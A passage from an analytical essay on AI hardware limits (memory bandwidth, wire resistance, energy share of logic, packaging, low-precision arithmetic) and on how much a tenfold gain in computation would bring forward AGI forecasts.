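In October 2026 Todd reported that all the sources of progress he had expected to last through 2028 were still working. That counts against an early slowdown, though it doesn't test the argument about 2030. The limits described here would reduce growth rather than end it, so a tenfold gain in the 2030s would most likely bring AGI forward by one to three years. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 might then expect it in 2047 or 2048, while someone who expects it in 2029 has no reason to change the date.

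### Why ten times the transistors is not ten times the computation

These calculations start from a tenfold gain in useful computation per dollar. Ten times as many transistors would usually provide a much smaller gain, because a processor also has to fetch its data. Each time a language model produces a piece of text, the chips running it read much of the model from memory, along with stored data about the conversation so far.

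Suppose a chip can do 2,000 trillion operations a second but read only 8 trillion bytes a second from memory. To run at full speed, it has to perform 250 operations on each byte it reads. A task that needs only 50 operations per byte leaves its arithmetic circuits idle 80% of the time. With ten times as many circuits and the same memory speed, they would be idle 98% of the time, and the task would take just as long.

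AI agents make memory more important. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models, agents process about five times as much text as people do. Most of it is text they have already seen, which the system keeps in memory. Memory also limits how many AI chips companies can make, so *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases its forecast of chip production on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Better transistors in the processor would not ease the shortage of this memory.

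Wires are another obstacle, because signals have to travel within and between chips. Packing transistors more closely requires thinner wires, and very thin copper wires resist current much more than thicker ones. The added delay and heat cancel some of the benefit.

Energy use shows how limited the effect of a single improvement can be. Epoch AI estimates that the main AI processors in a leading AI data center draw about 40% of the power. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses. Even the processors use some of their energy to move data rather than do arithmetic.

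Suppose logic circuits use 30% of a system's energy and new transistors cut that part tenfold. Logic then uses 3% of the original total and everything else still uses 70%, which makes 73%. The same electricity does 1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.37 times as much work. If the logic used no energy at all, the gain would still be only 1.43 times. (It would be somewhat larger if the system also needed less cooling.)

If electricity is what limits AI developers, this 1.37-fold gain saves about six weeks at current growth rates, according to the time-saved formula. Even in the table's slowest case, it saves only five and a half months.

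### Hardware advances that could come sooner

Advances in memory and in the connections between chips may matter more for AI than new transistors, and several should arrive sooner. Li (2026) reports in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, which suggests that improvements in these produced much of the difference.

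**Packaging** puts processors and memory closer together, which shortens the wires between them. It is already widely used, but limited factory capacity for the most advanced packaging has also restricted the supply of AI chips.

Memory makers already stack storage cells in hundreds of layers, which nobody can yet do with logic. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) report in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that SK Hynix's 321-layer flash memory stores 44% more data per wafer than its 238-layer version. But flash is too slow to replace the memory beside an AI processor, where more bandwidth would help most.

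**Better links** could reduce the energy needed to move data. Optical links, which send data as light, use less energy than copper over longer distances and could let more chips work together as one machine. Inside the chip, Samsung has made very thin ruthenium wires with 46% less resistance by controlling how the metal's crystals line up. imec plans to start replacing copper with ruthenium before it introduces 2D channels.

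**Lower-precision arithmetic** stores each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data a chip has to move by a factor of four and lets it do more operations at once. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year leaves out the gain in operations, because Epoch counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. But Epoch also found that new number formats have taken three to four years to become widespread. The method also has a limit, because a number can't have less than one bit.

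AI-assisted chip design could produce better layouts and shorten the time between chip generations. Factories would still have to make and test each design, and their equipment is scarce. Wong and colleagues warn that the supply of chipmaking machines may soon limit production.

Lower precision and packaging look like the most dependable gains before 2030, because companies already use both. For the same reason, current growth rates include part of their benefit.

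### Whether AGI needs new ideas instead

All these estimates assume that more effective compute leads to AGI. Some researchers think AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet, such as a way for AI to keep learning on the job as people do. If they are right, faster chips alone would not be enough to reach AGI.

Recent experience gives this view some support. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Reasoning models also depended on a new way of training, and making the older models bigger would not have been a substitute for it.

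The usual reply is that more computation also speeds up the search for ideas. Researchers have to test an idea to know whether it works, and small tests can mislead them. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also make a good idea look useless. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so a researcher who had thought of it then might have tried it, seen no benefit and given up.

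This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't make a hardware breakthrough much more valuable. Suppose the missing idea would take ten years to find at today's pace of research, and that pace rises with the square root of available computation, as it does if researchers and chips matter equally. If computation were otherwise constant, a breakthrough that multiplied it by ten would cut the search to 3.2 years. But if computation is already growing 5.2-fold a year, the search takes 2.7 years without the breakthrough and 1.6 with it, a saving of about 14 months.

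Ideas that depend on slow results from the real world would benefit less.
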